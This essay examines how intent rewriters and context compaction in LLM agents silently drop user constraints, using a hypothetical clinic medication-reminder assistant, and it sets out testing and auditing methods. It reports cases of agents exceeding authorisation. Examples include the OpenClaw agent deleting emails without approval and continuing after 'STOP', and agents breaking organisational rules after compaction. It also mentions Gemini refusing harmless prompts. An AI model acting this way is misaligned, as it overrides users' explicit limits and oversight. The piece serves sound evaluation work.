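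Plain summarisation slightly raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score, but the model's score fell from 52.5% to 44.9% on database queries and from 64.9% to 62.0% on mathematics. Gains on the other two kinds of task outweighed these losses. A clinic that used the model only for database queries would have got better results without the summaries.

The experiment's conditions favored the rewriter. The simulated users revealed their requirements in a logical order. The system also derived its rewriting rules from five examples per task, each paired with the full, correct instruction, whereas a clinic rarely has a record of what its patients meant.

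Rules learned this way may also help in one setting and do harm in another. Under one rule that Liu and colleagues print, the rewriter removes "partial confirmations" and conversational words such as "actually". This is sensible enough for a mathematics problem. In the clinic, it would remove the partial confirmation "8 is fine", which is the patient's only mention of the hour. It would also remove "actually", which people often use to begin a correction.

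### What a perfect restatement would achieve

*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) comes close to showing how well a rewriter could do if it never made a mistake. It turns ordinary benchmark questions into conversations in which a simulated user reveals details gradually, revises them, or switches to a related task. Each conversation ends at the original benchmark question, so the answer key still works.

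On 100 database questions, GPT 5.5 scored 80% when it got the question in a single turn and 65% when the user had switched tasks along the way. The score rose to 75% when the simulator that generated the conversation added an exact statement of what the user now wanted. Because that statement came from a program with access to the right answer rather than from a rewriter, the 75% is closer to an upper limit for this kind of help than to a test of rewriting.

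The comparison with RECAP is imperfect because GPT 5.5 still saw the whole conversation alongside the statement, and old messages may have distracted it. RECAP's planner sees only the rewrite, so it avoids that distraction but cannot detect a wrong rewrite. The remaining five-point gap also represents only five questions.

Tack and colleagues separately measured how well a model tracks what the user wants, which is the rewriter's job. After each turn in mathematics conversations, they asked GPT 5.1 to state the user's current intent, and another model checked the answer.

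| What the user did | Correct when it happened once | Correct when it happened twice |
|---|---|---|
| Revealed a new detail | 99% | 98% |
| Revised a detail | 98% | 96% |
| Switched to another task | 89% | 82% |

Suppose that 50 of the clinic's 300 daily requests contain one revised detail, and that its rewriter is also 98% accurate. The rewriter would then get about one patient's request wrong each day. The clinic's true rate could be better or worse, because patients' messages differ from school mathematics problems.

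Models newer than GPT 5.1 have the same problem. In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on conversations containing requests that the user later replaced or withdrew. They kept a withdrawn request only if obeying it would change the verdict on the final answer, so it is somewhat like a critical field. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 59.2% of tasks completely when it got the final request directly and 18.4% in the hardest conversations. GPT-5.4 fell from 60.8% to 22.4%. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) also reports losses on clarified, rejected and revised requests in four domains, which can persist or deepen as the dialogue continues.

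The average score fell from 0.778 for a single turn to 0.469 for conversations with changes of mind. In equally long conversations without those changes, it was 0.734, so length alone does not explain the drop.

Zhang and colleagues then built a tracker that is close to an intent rewriter. It keeps a list of what the user currently wants, removes whatever the user has replaced, and gives the result to the agent. The tracker raised the average score from 0.367 to 0.467. Supplying the true final intent raised it to 0.549, so the tracker achieved a little over half of the possible gain. Two existing systems that only compress the history scored 0.354 and 0.392, close to the original 0.367.

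Compression helps so little partly because a summary can keep conclusions drawn from a request the user has abandoned. Suppose a patient asks for reminders on Tuesdays, and the agent says the first will arrive on 13 October, a Tuesday. The patient then changes the day to Monday. A summary might correctly replace Tuesday with Monday but still keep 13 October. Zhang and colleagues' tracker therefore also removes conclusions that depended on the old request.

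Their results for agents that use tools are more mixed. Scores on a set of function-calling tasks went up when the user's intent changed, against the general trend. In a live environment with tools, leaving out a final restatement lowered partial credit by 0.103 but did not change the share of fully correct outcomes. An agent that makes one simple function call, like the clinic's, may therefore be affected less than the headline figures imply. Stronger models have also appeared since these tests, so I trust the studies more on which kinds of mistake to expect than on how often they occur.

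### Seven ways a rewrite can go wrong

Unlike scores, research on *context compaction* shows, to some extent, which words went missing. Compaction software replaces a long conversation with a summary so that an agent can keep working without running out of context space. Its purpose differs from that of intent rewriting, but in both cases the agent continues from text that a model wrote in place of the user's words.

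*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) opens with an example in which a user asks an agent to suggest emails to delete and adds, "Don't act until I tell you to." The agent complies at first. Then the software compacts the conversation into a summary that leaves out the condition and turns the request for suggestions into an order to delete promotional and spam emails. When the user tells the agent to continue, it deletes 10 emails without approval.

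The table below gives an example of each main error and what it might look like in the clinic. Not every example comes from an intent rewriter. In the restaurant case, the planner misread the raw conversation.

| Error | Example | In the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Condition dropped | A summary omits "Don't act until I tell you to" (*Lost in Context Compaction*) | "Mondays" disappears from the methotrexate request |
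| Agent's suggestion taken as the user's wish | The agent asks "pasta or pizza", and the plan includes searches for both (Mitra and colleagues) | "Daily", the chat agent's word, appears in the methotrexate rewrite |
| Old goal kept | A user switches from cake to cookies, and the summary still includes baking a cake (Mitra and colleagues) | A patient decides to move an appointment after first asking to cancel it, and the rewrite cancels it |
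| Refinement mistaken for a new goal | "Learn Python and JavaScript" becomes "Build mobile and web apps" (Mitra and colleagues) | A patient wants an earlier appointment to discuss a new prescription, and the rewrite asks only for the prescription |
| Assumption added | The rewriter assumes that the user has Excel 2016 (Sarkar and colleagues) | "The blue one" becomes a named inhaler when the patient meant the tablets |
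| Question turned into an order | A request for deletion suggestions becomes an instruction to delete (*Lost in Context Compaction*) | "Should I stop taking it before my operation?" becomes "Cancel the medication reminders" |
| Meaning softened by content moderation | The rewriter assumes that a user who asked for an inappropriate story wants a humorous one (Sarkar and colleagues) | A message about suicidal thoughts becomes "Find information about low mood" |

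The methotrexate error belongs in the first two rows. The patient never wanted a daily reminder, so the error does not belong under "old goal kept", and a developer who tested only whether the rewriter follows users' changes of mind could miss it.

Preventing one of these errors can make another more likely. Hiding the agent's messages, as discussed earlier, keeps out "daily" but can also lose facts that the patient needs. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* reports that its method of rebuilding a conversation lost most of the correct facts planted in it. Similarly, telling a rewriter to watch for abandoned goals could help in the cake example but hurt the person who wants to learn Python.

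Tack and colleagues had to deal with dropped details in their own work. For some experiments, they used a model to make their simulated users' messages sound more natural without changing what the messages asked for. Software picked out the numbers, names and other important values in each message and checked that the rewrite kept them. If any were missing, the model tried again with stricter instructions, and if that failed too, the software used the original message.

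The same check would detect that the methotrexate rewrite omitted "Mondays". It would also raise a false alarm whenever a rewriter correctly left out something the user had abandoned, and it could miss a question that had been rewritten as an order if the names and numbers were intact.

### Better averages with serious errors

A rewriter might reduce serious mistakes along with the rest, but the gains above do not show that it will. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that compaction barely changed the benchmark scores of agents with very large contexts. In real coding sessions, however, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone six times more often than descriptions of what to build. An agent can often recover the state of its work by rereading the files, but it cannot recover a dropped instruction such as "don't touch this folder"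 that way if the user gave it only in the conversation.

Those instructions resemble the ones that matter most in the clinic, such as "only on Mondays" or "don't tell my husband". An agent that ignored them can still get full marks on a test that checks only whether it created the reminder or sent the letter.

A rewriter could raise an assistant's success rate and still increase the number of dangerous mistakes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an assistant without a rewriter gets 100 of every 1,000 requests wrong, and one of those mistakes puts a patient at risk. With a rewriter, it gets 50 wrong, and three of those put patients at risk. The success rate rises from 90% to 95%, but the number of dangerous mistakes triples. None of these studies shows that rewriting does this, but they can't rule it out because they did not score mistakes by the harm they could cause.

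They are also too small to find rare errors. If a rewriter makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 requests, a sample of 100 rewrites will contain no example of it about nine times out of ten. At 300 requests a day, the clinic's rewriter would make that mistake about twice a week.

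## Why a wrong rewrite raises no alarm

The clinic's rewriter could make that mistake twice a week without leaving anything unusual in the records. A *silent failure* is an error that produces no refusal, error message or other noticeable sign. Wrong rewrites tend to be silent failures because the later components work from the rewrite, so their results agree with it.

### Following the daily reminder

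The methotrexate patient wrote, "8 is fine. Mondays, as always," and the rewriter produced "Set a daily 8:00 methotrexate reminder." Suppose the clinic also has an automated check that compares each finished action with the rewrite.

| Who or what comes next | What it works from | What would raise an alarm | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | The rewrite | An instruction that it cannot turn into steps | It produces a valid two-step plan |
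| Reminder service | The planned entry | A missing or malformed field | It creates the reminder and reports success |
| Automated check | The rewrite and the new reminder | A difference between them | Both contain "daily" and "8:00", so the reminder passes |
| Chat agent | The success report | A failed step | It writes, "Your 8:00 methotrexate reminder is set" |
| Patient | The chat agent's reply | A wrong medicine or hour | Both are right, so the patient closes the page |

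Every component after the rewriter works correctly. The automated check confirms that the planner followed its instruction, but not that the instruction matched the patient's request. The first sign of the error is the alarm on Tuesday morning, when the patient may already be about to take the tablets.

Suppose the rewriter had dropped the hour instead and produced "Set a daily methotrexate reminder." The service needs a time, so it would return an error, and the chat agent would ask the patient again. If the rewriter had refused a request about medicines, the patient would probably have phoned the clinic. Either failure wastes time and could delay a dose, but someone notices it straight away.

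The error gets through because the rewriter supplied a valid but wrong frequency. Software can easily detect a blank field, but a wrong "daily" looks the same as a correct one. A developer who tells the rewriter to fill gaps with reasonable assumptions, as Mitra and colleagues do, will therefore see fewer error messages, partly because some errors no longer trigger one. A clinic that judges its assistant by complaints and error logs could mistake this for an improvement.

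### What the planner cannot recover

A better planner could not recover "Mondays" from the rewrite, and information theory gives a precise reason. Let U be what the user wants, C the conversation, R the rewrite and P the plan. If the rewriter works only from the conversation and the planner works only from the rewrite, these form a chain:

U → C → R → P

The *mutual information* between two things, such as I(U; P), measures in bits how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. A standard theorem, the *data-processing inequality*, says that no later step in such a chain can add information about the beginning:

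I(U; P) ≤ I(U; R) ≤ I(U; C)

Two hypothetical patients are equally likely to contact the assistant. One takes methotrexate weekly for arthritis and answers, "8 is fine. Mondays, as always." The other takes it daily for cancer and answers, "8 is fine." Their answers distinguish the two schedules, so the conversation carries one bit of information about the frequency. If the rewriter sends the planner the same line for both patients, that bit is lost, and the planner can give them different reminders only by chance.

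The theorem limits what the planner can learn about this patient, but the planner may still have general knowledge. A model trained on medical text might flag a daily methotrexate reminder because most people who take the drug for arthritis take it weekly. It could not use that knowledge to restore "don't tell my husband", because most patients never make that request.

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, found a similar difference when agents continued from compacted conversations. Some tasks had rules that an organisation might choose, such as a $100 limit on purchases. Others had rules that models often follow anyway, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. None of the seven models broke any rules when the rules were in view. After compaction, the violation rate rose by 50 percentage points for the organisation's own rules and by 6 points for the others.

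Chen also swapped summaries between models. An agent running on GLM-5.1 broke the organisation's rules in 7% of runs when it continued from its own summaries and in 53% when it continued from DeepSeek's. In another test, GLM-5.1 broke a rule 60% of the time when the summary omitted it and never when Chen put it back. Each combination in the swap had only 15 runs, and Chen set a tight word limit for the summaries, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere. But the pattern fits the theorem, since replacing the acting model does not restore a missing rule.

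Repeated rewriting can make the loss worse. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, agents started a programming task with three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary omitted about one rule and the tenth omitted about two, even though the prompt included an explicit instruction to keep constraints. Each summary was based on the previous one, so a dropped rule could not be recovered. A clinic assistant that updates its previous rewrite after every message, instead of rereading the conversation, would run the same risk.

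### Why rewriting can still help

The earlier experiments show that planners don't make full use of what they receive, so the inequality doesn't prove that the planner should always get the raw conversation.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 conversations all contain the correct frequency, but the planner misreads it in 30 of them. A rewriter gets it right in 90, and the planner follows every rewrite. Errors fall from 30 to 10, even though the rewriter discards information, so the clinic should probably use it if the errors are equally harmful. However, a better planner could have fixed some of the original 30 errors, but could do little about the 10 that remain after rewriting if those rewrites lack the right frequency. The case for rewriting therefore weakens as planners improve.

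Liu and colleagues explain the benefit by splitting the task into two parts:

Prob(response | conversation) = Σ Prob(response | intent) × Prob(intent | conversation)

The sum covers every intent the user might have. The first factor is the model's ability to carry out a known intent, and the second is its ability to infer the intent from the conversation. Liu and colleagues argue that models are good at carrying out intents but bad at inferring them, so a separate rewriter should do the inferring. The formula assumes that the rest of the conversation doesn't matter once the intent is known, which is doubtful for an agent that still needs the results of earlier lookups.

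They also argue that the conversation often lacks information, so they give the rewriter lessons from past interactions. A rewriter with an outside source no longer fits the simple chain above. For example, a rewriter that could read the patient's prescription might correctly write "weekly" even if the patient never mentioned a day.

Liu and colleagues' experiment doesn't really test that argument, though. The simulated users revealed all the pieces of the original instruction, and the lessons came from other tasks, so most of the improvement must have come from better use of what was already in the conversation. They acknowledge that the model "usually has access to the raw information" in these tests.

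### How the agent's word becomes the patient's

The raw conversation shows who wrote each message, so a reader can see that the chat agent suggested "daily" and the patient wrote "Mondays". The rewrite removes this information.

Liu and colleagues deliberately prompt the rewriter to write in the first person, without commentary, so that another assistant can receive the text "exactly as if it came directly from the User". This is useful in practice because models do well when a user gives them a complete instruction in one message. But the assistant that receives the text cannot tell which parts the user said and which parts the rewriter guessed. In the clinic, the chat agent's suggestion of "daily" would carry the same authority as the patient's own words.

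The rewriter can also hide uncertainty. One rule derived by Liu and colleagues' system is to replace ambiguous terms with precise language. If a patient writes, "Mondays, I think, but check with the nurse," a precise version might be "Set a weekly reminder for Monday," which would give the planner no reason to involve the nurse.

Another derived rule tells the rewriter to take details only from the user and ignore the assistant's replies, which should keep out some of the assistant's suggestions. But someone who sees only the finished text cannot check whether the rewriter obeyed the rule. Liu and colleagues call their rewriter a "transparent alignment layer". Engineers often use "transparent" for a component that users do not notice, which is nearly the opposite of what a reviewer needs.

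### Why a second check may add nothing

Suppose that each of two checks misses 20% of wrong rewrites. If their misses are independent, an error that gets past one check is no more likely than any other error to get past its partner. Together they miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, or 4%. The general formula, for checks A and B, is:

Prob(both miss) = Prob(A misses) × Prob(B misses, given that A missed)

Now suppose that both checks read only the rewrite. Of 100 wrong rewrites, 80 contain something visibly odd, such as an impossible date, and 20 read normally but omit something the patient said. Each check catches the 80 odd ones and misses the 20 omissions. Each still misses 20% on its own, but the two together also miss 20%, five times as many as the independent pair. A third check of the same kind would miss the same 20.

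A human reviewer can miss the same errors. A nurse who sees only the rewritten request may object on medical grounds to "Set a daily 8:00 methotrexate reminder," but will have no reason to object if the rewriter has changed the day of an ordinary appointment. The clinic might list the automated check and the nurse as two safeguards, but for that error they give no more protection than one.

A check that reads the raw conversation is better, but it can still share the rewriter's weaknesses. A second language model might also take "8 is fine" as agreement to a daily reminder. Liu and colleagues found that models of different sizes and from different companies lost a similar proportion of their scores on fragmented conversations. The researchers suspect that the models share assumptions about what an average user wants. The similar losses are a reason not to assume that the models' errors are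 independent, though they don't prove that the models make the same mistakes.

Automated checkers with access to both texts don't always agree either. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* used a language model to compare users' instructions with the summaries of real coding sessions, and the model marked 19% of the instructions as missing. A model from another family marked 24.5% as missing.

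The prescription is a better source for a second check because it does not depend on how any model interpreted the conversation. It can be out of date, but there is little reason to expect it to be wrong for the same patients as the rewriter. It covers only medicines, so it would not help to check a rewritten message about an appointment or a request for privacy.

### Who relies on the rewrite

Patients rely on the rewrite without knowing it exists. When they read in the reply that the reminder is set, they reasonably assume it covers everything they asked for. Telling them to "check important information" helps little when the reply omits the frequency.

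Developers rely on the rewrite when they build and test later components as if it were the original request. A planner can then score perfectly by always following the rewrite, even when the rewrite is wrong. Keeping the original conversation does not solve this by itself. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* tested a version of an agent that saved its full history to a file before each compaction, with the file's location included in the summary. Its task scores were no better than with ordinary summaries. The scores don't show whether the agents recovered any lost rules, but an agent has little reason to open the file if the summary looks complete.

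Reviewers may also rely on the plan. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced programmers treated a coding agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. In the clinic, that belief would be correct, because the plan says "daily" and the agent creates a daily reminder. A nurse who approves the plan has checked it against what the agent will do, but the error happened earlier, in the rewriting of the patient's message.

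A nurse who sees only the rewrite has no other information about what the patient wrote, so it is unfair to blame automation bias. Training in critical thinking would not supply that information. Automation bias becomes a possible explanation only when the nurse can see the word "Mondays" and approves the daily reminder anyway.

### Cases from deployed systems

OpenAI's widely used image generator DALL-E 3 had a hidden rewriter. By default, its API sent each prompt to GPT-4, which usually added detail or restructured the wording before the image model received it. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) reports a December 2023 study of this rewriting with 1,893 participants. Each person tried at least ten times to reproduce a target picture using DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3 with rewriting, or DALL-E 3 with an added instruction that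 suppressed most of the rewriting.

When people wrote prompts to reproduce a target picture, GPT-4's automatic rewriting of those prompts erased 58% of the improvement that DALL-E 3 otherwise brought over DALL-E 2. Participants saw their pictures beside the target, so they could notice a poor match, but nobody had told them that GPT-4 might change their prompts. They could easily have blamed their own wording and tried again, and GPT-4 would have rewritten the new prompt too. OpenAI intended the rewriting to improve image quality, not to help people copy a picture, so this was a hard test for it. The similarity scores also don't show how often GPT-4 dropped a particular instruction.

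Google's Gemini image generator is a less certain case. In February 2024, Google paused Gemini's images of people about three weeks after launch. Morris (2024), in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*, reported criticism of historically inaccurate pictures. Some accounts blame hidden changes to users' prompts, but Google's explanation does not confirm this. Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, attributed the pictures to "tuning" meant to show a range of people, which failed to account for prompts where a range was wrong. Whatever the mechanism, users soon noticed the problem because they could see the pictures. Gemini also refused some harmless prompts, which users could notice even faster.

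The clearest example of a lost instruction comes from Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta. Willison (2026) reproduces her February 2026 post about OpenClaw, an AI agent running on her own computer. She asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to." According to Yue, the size of her inbox triggered compaction, which lost the instruction. The agent then started deleting emails.

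Yue got no warning that the instruction was gone, but she noticed the deletions quickly. A screenshot shows that at 6:00 pm she asked what was going on, and at 6:03 she wrote "STOP OPENCLAW", while the agent kept issuing commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. If she had left the agent working overnight, she might not have known until morning.

Yue diagnosed the cause herself and was not sure her diagnosis was complete. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that she had already deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find and might have missed one. Accounts of the damage differ. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, wrote that the agent deleted Yue's entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* reports that it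 attempted to delete emails.

Yue had used the same workflow in a test inbox for weeks, and it worked well there. But by her account, the size of the real inbox triggered compaction, so the step that failed probably never ran during the trial. A clinic could make the same mistake by testing its rewriter only on short, tidy requests.

The email example in *Lost in Context Compaction* comes from an experiment that re-created Yue's case. The agent made no unauthorized deletions in 100 sessions before compaction, but made them in 30 sessions afterwards. When the user repeated the instruction in the next message, that number fell to 13.

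The summary lost the instruction in 75 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 28 of those and left the inbox untouched in the other 47. Someone who checked only for missing emails would have counted all 47 as successes.

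## Testing a rewriter before and after launch

Counting wrong reminders would mislead the clinic in the same way, so a useful test compares the rewrite with what the patient wrote. Before launch, the work has five steps:

1. Collect conversations from the clinic's own patients and services.
2. Mark the critical fields in each conversation.
3. Write difficult variants for each known type of error.
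4. Compare every rewrite with the raw conversation, field by field.
5. Run the planner with and without the rewriter.

### Building the test set

The clinic probably has suitable material in its web chats, text messages and phone transcripts, if privacy law lets it use them. It should replace real names with invented ones instead of deleting them, because the recipient is a critical field. People may write differently to a chatbot than to a receptionist, so the clinic could also run the assistant for a few weeks without letting it act, while staff handle each request as usual.

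Mitra and colleagues discarded conversations from RECAP in which the chat agent made things up or tried to do the user's task, which made sense for a benchmark about users' intent. A clinic should keep such conversations in its test set, because its own chat agent will sometimes suggest something wrong, as it did with "daily". The test set should also include long conversations. In a preliminary test on synthetic conversations, annotators preferred the plan from the rewrite in 50% of short conversations and 63% of long ones, so short conversations alone would poorly represent what the rewriter does.

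Two people should then separately record the value of each critical field, before either has seen a rewrite. For the methotrexate request, they would write down the medicine, "once a week, on Mondays" and "8:00", and note which message each value came from. If the patient never gave a value, they mark the field "not stated". If they disagree, the conversation may be ambiguous, and the right response may be to ask the patient.

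The difficult variants should cover each of the seven errors described earlier, and they work best in pairs that differ in one detail. The two methotrexate patients from earlier, one on a weekly dose and one on a daily dose, are such a pair. Without the patient on the daily dose, a rewriter that always wrote "weekly" would pass. Similarly, a case in which the user really changes their mind should be paired with one in which the user only seems to change the subject.

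Some variants should test whether the rewriter adds things the user didn't say. *Faithful Query Resolution for Conversational Search* (2026) warns that context can introduce a task, a preference or a personal constraint that the user never mentioned, and it limits its rewriter to edits that make the request interpretable. That design came from looking at examples, without a count of how often the problem occurs. For the clinic, a variant might feature a patient who has mentioned several morning appointments and now asks for "anything next week", in which case the rewrite should not add "morning".

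### Comparing fields and plans

The tester records whether the rewrite kept, changed or left out each marked field. The tester also lists anything the rewrite added. The results need a separate line for each type of field. If a rewriter gets 990 of 1,000 fields right and all ten mistakes are in frequencies, an overall score of 99% doesn't show that the mistakes are all of one type.

Gaps are easier to see when a rewriter has to fill in a fixed form. *AbsenceBench* (2025) found that language models are poor at detecting removed text and do worse when less is missing, but improve substantially when a placeholder marks each gap. A field such as "Frequency: ____" likewise shows a checker where to look for missing information.

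Next, the tester gives the same planner the raw conversation and the rewrite, with the reminder service replaced by a copy that contacts nobody. Each conversation has one of four results:

| | Right from the rewrite | Wrong from the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| **Right from the raw conversation** | The rewriter made no difference | The rewriter caused an error |
| **Wrong from the raw conversation** | The rewriter prevented an error | Neither input worked |

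A clinic can accept a rewriter that causes some errors if it prevents more, but only after someone has read both the errors it causes and the errors it prevents, and judged how much harm each could do. The planner should run several times on each conversation because the result can change from run to run.

Automatic measures of how much two plans differ are little use here. Mitra and colleagues compare plans by number of steps, number of arrows, and *graph edit distance*, the smallest number of changes that would give one plan the shape of the other. A plan for a daily reminder and a plan for a weekly one both have two steps and one arrow, so all three measures give a difference of zero, and the tester has to compare the frequencies directly.

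Checking that the two inputs lead to the same plan is also not enough. Tack and colleagues faced a similar problem when they used a model to extract the intent from benchmark questions. A judge first rejected any extraction that lacked a necessary condition. A solver then answered both the original question and the extracted version, and they kept the extraction if the answers matched or if the extracted version led to the answer in the key. This catches extractions that look complete but change the task. In the clinic, though, the planner could share the rewriter's misreading and both plans would contain "daily", so the marked fields have to serve as the answer key.

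### Entailment checks in both directions

Software can do part of the comparison by testing for *entailment*. One text entails another if a reader who accepts the first should also accept the second. A natural language inference model estimates the probabilities that one text entails another, contradicts it, or does neither.

The tester finds additions by checking whether the conversation entails everything in the rewrite, and omissions by checking whether the rewrite entails each marked field. The omission check should use only those fields because a good rewrite leaves out greetings and abandoned requests, so it does not entail the whole conversation.

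| Rewrite | Does the conversation entail it? | Does it entail "once a week, on Mondays"? |
|---|---|---|
| Set a methotrexate reminder for 8:00 every Monday | Yes | Yes |
| Set an 8:00 methotrexate reminder | Yes | No: omission |
| Set a methotrexate reminder for 8:00 every Monday and copy in the patient's wife | No: addition | Yes |
| Set a daily 8:00 methotrexate reminder | No: addition | No: omission |

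If the field contained only "a reminder on Mondays", the dangerous rewrite could pass the omission check, because a daily alarm does ring on Mondays.

Park and Zubiaga (2026), in *BiCon-Gate*, used checks in both directions to decide whether a fact-checking system should accept a rewritten claim from a dialogue or go back to the original. They combine three numbers into a score:

score = 0.4e + 0.2s + 0.4(1 − c)

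Here e is the lower of the two entailment probabilities, s is the similarity between the original and rewritten claims, and c is the higher of the two contradiction probabilities. For fact-checking, the system accepts a rewrite that scores at least 0.70.

Replacing pronouns with the names they referred to improved the search for evidence but lowered the final fact-checking score from 22.60 to 20.73. With the gate, the score rose to 23.22. A clinic should not copy the gate's formula, however, because if the two texts are very similar and nothing in them conflicts, a rewrite passes with an entailment probability of only 0.25 (0.4 × 0.25 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.70). A rewrite that drops one word can easily fit this pattern. For a critical field, failing either check should be enough to reject the rewrite.

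A strict check can also reject good rewrites. Park and Zubiaga's gate accepted about 47% of the pronoun replacements, but only 0.92% of the rewrites that a language model produced in one go, which are closer to what an intent rewriter does. A clinic with such a gate would almost never use its rewriter. The clinic should therefore count how many good rewrites a check rejects and set the threshold on its own conversations, since Park and Zubiaga warn that their threshold may not suit other data.

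### How well software finds additions and omissions

Additions are easier to find. *An Agentic Approach with Evidence-Grounded Verification for Multimodal Emotion Reasoning in Conversation* (2026) checked each claim against the evidence cited for it. An inference model and a prompted language model each agreed with human labels on 84% of 56 pairs. With so few pairs, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 72% to 91%, and describing emotions is very different from setting reminders.

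In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) planted mistakes in answer keys and asked three models to correct them. The models caught 71–86% of the wrong entries that had been added. The two smaller models caught only 10–15% of the entries that had been removed. The largest caught 37.5%, but it also proposed an average of 5.46 unnecessary additions to each correct key. A reviewer can question an entry that is there, but has to think of a missing one unprompted. The models had no source text to consult, so checking a rewrite against a conversation should be easier.

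Missing facts are hard to detect even when the source text is available. In *COVERAGE-TRACE*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) made a second version of each of 80 meeting summaries with one fact missing. They scored each method by how often it would rate a summary with a missing fact as more suspicious than a complete one, so guessing scores 0.5. The best ordinary entailment check scored 0.640, even though it was given the fact to look for. A language model that was given the source and the summary and asked eight times whether anything was missing scored 0.552.

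Their own method changes the fact in the source, for example from "three quarters" to "two thirds", and measures how far the probability a model assigns to the summary falls. The fall should be larger if the summary contains the fact. This method scored between 0.764 and 0.825 on four models. But rewording the fact without changing its meaning also affected the result, and after an adjustment for that, the simpler version of the method scored only 0.591 to 0.624.

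The clinic can use the same idea more simply because it can rerun its rewriter. A tester changes "Mondays" to "Thursdays" in the conversation and asks for a new rewrite. If the rewriter still produces "Set a daily 8:00 methotrexate reminder", the patient's choice of day had no effect on the rewrite.

In medical records, omissions are more common than unsupported statements and harder to detect. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 147 AI-generated chart summaries in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions and 5 unsupported statements. Its detector learns from old summaries which facts clinicians tend to include, then checks whether a new summary covers them. Two clinicians reviewed the detector's ten strongest candidates for each of 25 hospital stays, and at least one of them confirmed an average of 5.6 of the ten as meaningful omissions. When a language model judged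 importance instead, the average was 3.3. This comparison did not measure how many omissions both systems missed, but it suggests that a checker works better when it is told what clinicians care about. The clinic's list of critical fields provides that information directly.

Most of the models in these omission tests are small or old, and current ones may do better. The clinic can test its own checker by deleting "Mondays" from correct rewrites and counting how often the checker flags the omission.

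### How many cases are enough

Suppose that the tester compares n conversations with their rewrites and finds no serious error. If the true error rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n.

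| Cases without a serious error | 95% upper bound | What the clinic could still see at 300 requests a day |
|---|---|---|
| 45 (the size of RECAP's test split) | 6.7% | 20 serious errors a day |
| 810 (the size of the whole benchmark) | 0.37% | About 1 a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | About 2 a week |

The calculation assumes that the sample resembles real use, which is roughly true of conversations drawn at random from the clinic's own messages. The difficult variants are not representative, so the tester should keep them separate and use them only to find out which errors occur. RECAP's synthetic conversations would not be representative either, so a perfect result on all 810 would not show that the clinic's error rate is below 0.37%.

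A tester also cannot reach 3,000 cases by running 600 conversations five times each, because repeated runs of one conversation are not independent. If the tester finds an error and the developer fixes it, a clean second run on the same cases proves little, since the developer now knows what is in them. The tester needs new cases to bound the new version's error rate.

The bound is also weaker for the requests that matter most. If one request in 20 concerns a medicine, a random sample of 3,000 contains about 150 of them. With no errors among those, the upper bound for medicine requests is 2%. Lowering it to 0.1% would require 3,000 error-free medicine requests, which would take 200 days to collect at 15 a day. Unless the clinic has a large archive of past requests, it will have to launch without knowing whether such errors are rare enough, and protect medicine requests in some other way.

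### Why a model cannot be the only judge

Comparing 3,000 conversations at one minute each takes 50 hours, so developers will want to give the work to a language model. The language models used as judges in the studies of rewriting were not good enough to do it alone.

In RECAP, the judge chose between two plans or declared a tie. Untuned GPT-4.1 agreed with people on 45% of test comparisons. After training on people's choices, it agreed on 65% of the test comparisons, compared with 75% of those it had trained on. That 65% is not far above the roughly 58% that a judge would have scored on the original comparisons between rewriters by always answering "tie". The always-tie score may differ on the test set, because Mitra and colleagues added 40 harder pairs before they split the data. In one part of the study, pairs of human annotators gave the same answer 75.4% of the time.

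Sarkar and colleagues found a different problem when they compared GPT-4o's scores with their own on a five-point scale. The model gave one of the two extreme scores in 82% of cases, compared with 12% for people. It never gave the middle score, which people chose in 23% of cases, often because they could not tell which answer was better. The two sets of scores agreed moderately well (0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement), but only after the researchers dropped the cases that people had scored in the middle. If the clinic asked staff to read only the cases that such a judge marked as uncertain, they would have almost nothing to read.

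Models also disagree with clinicians about whether a summary covers a fact, a judgment close to the one needed for the field-by-field comparison. Lin and colleagues had two clinicians label 300 sentences. The clinicians' agreement with each other was 0.647, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The model's agreement with the two clinicians was 0.454 and 0.414.

A weak judge also undermines the sample-size calculation. If it catches a share d of serious errors, the upper bound on the error rate after finding none in n cases becomes about 3/(d × n). A judge that caught 15% of omissions, like the better of the two smaller models in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, could find nothing in 3,000 cases when the true rate was as high as 0.67%, or about two serious errors a day at 300 requests a day.

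A model can still save time by finding suspicious cases for staff to read first. Staff should compare every high-stakes request in the test set with its rewrite themselves, and do the same for a random sample of the other cases the model passed. That sample shows how much the model misses.

### Records and audits after launch

Once the assistant is running, the clinic needs a record of each request that contains:

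- the raw conversation, with anything the agent looked up
- the rewrite that the planner received
- the plan and the action, with a way to find the resulting reminder or appointment
- the versions of the model and the prompt
- any later correction or cancellation

The log has to store the rewrite itself, because if the software generates it again later, it may produce a different sentence and hide the error. Besides meeting any legal minimum, the clinic should keep the record for at least as long as the action has effects. For example, a reminder that repeats for a year is hard to investigate if the clinic deletes the conversation after 30 days.

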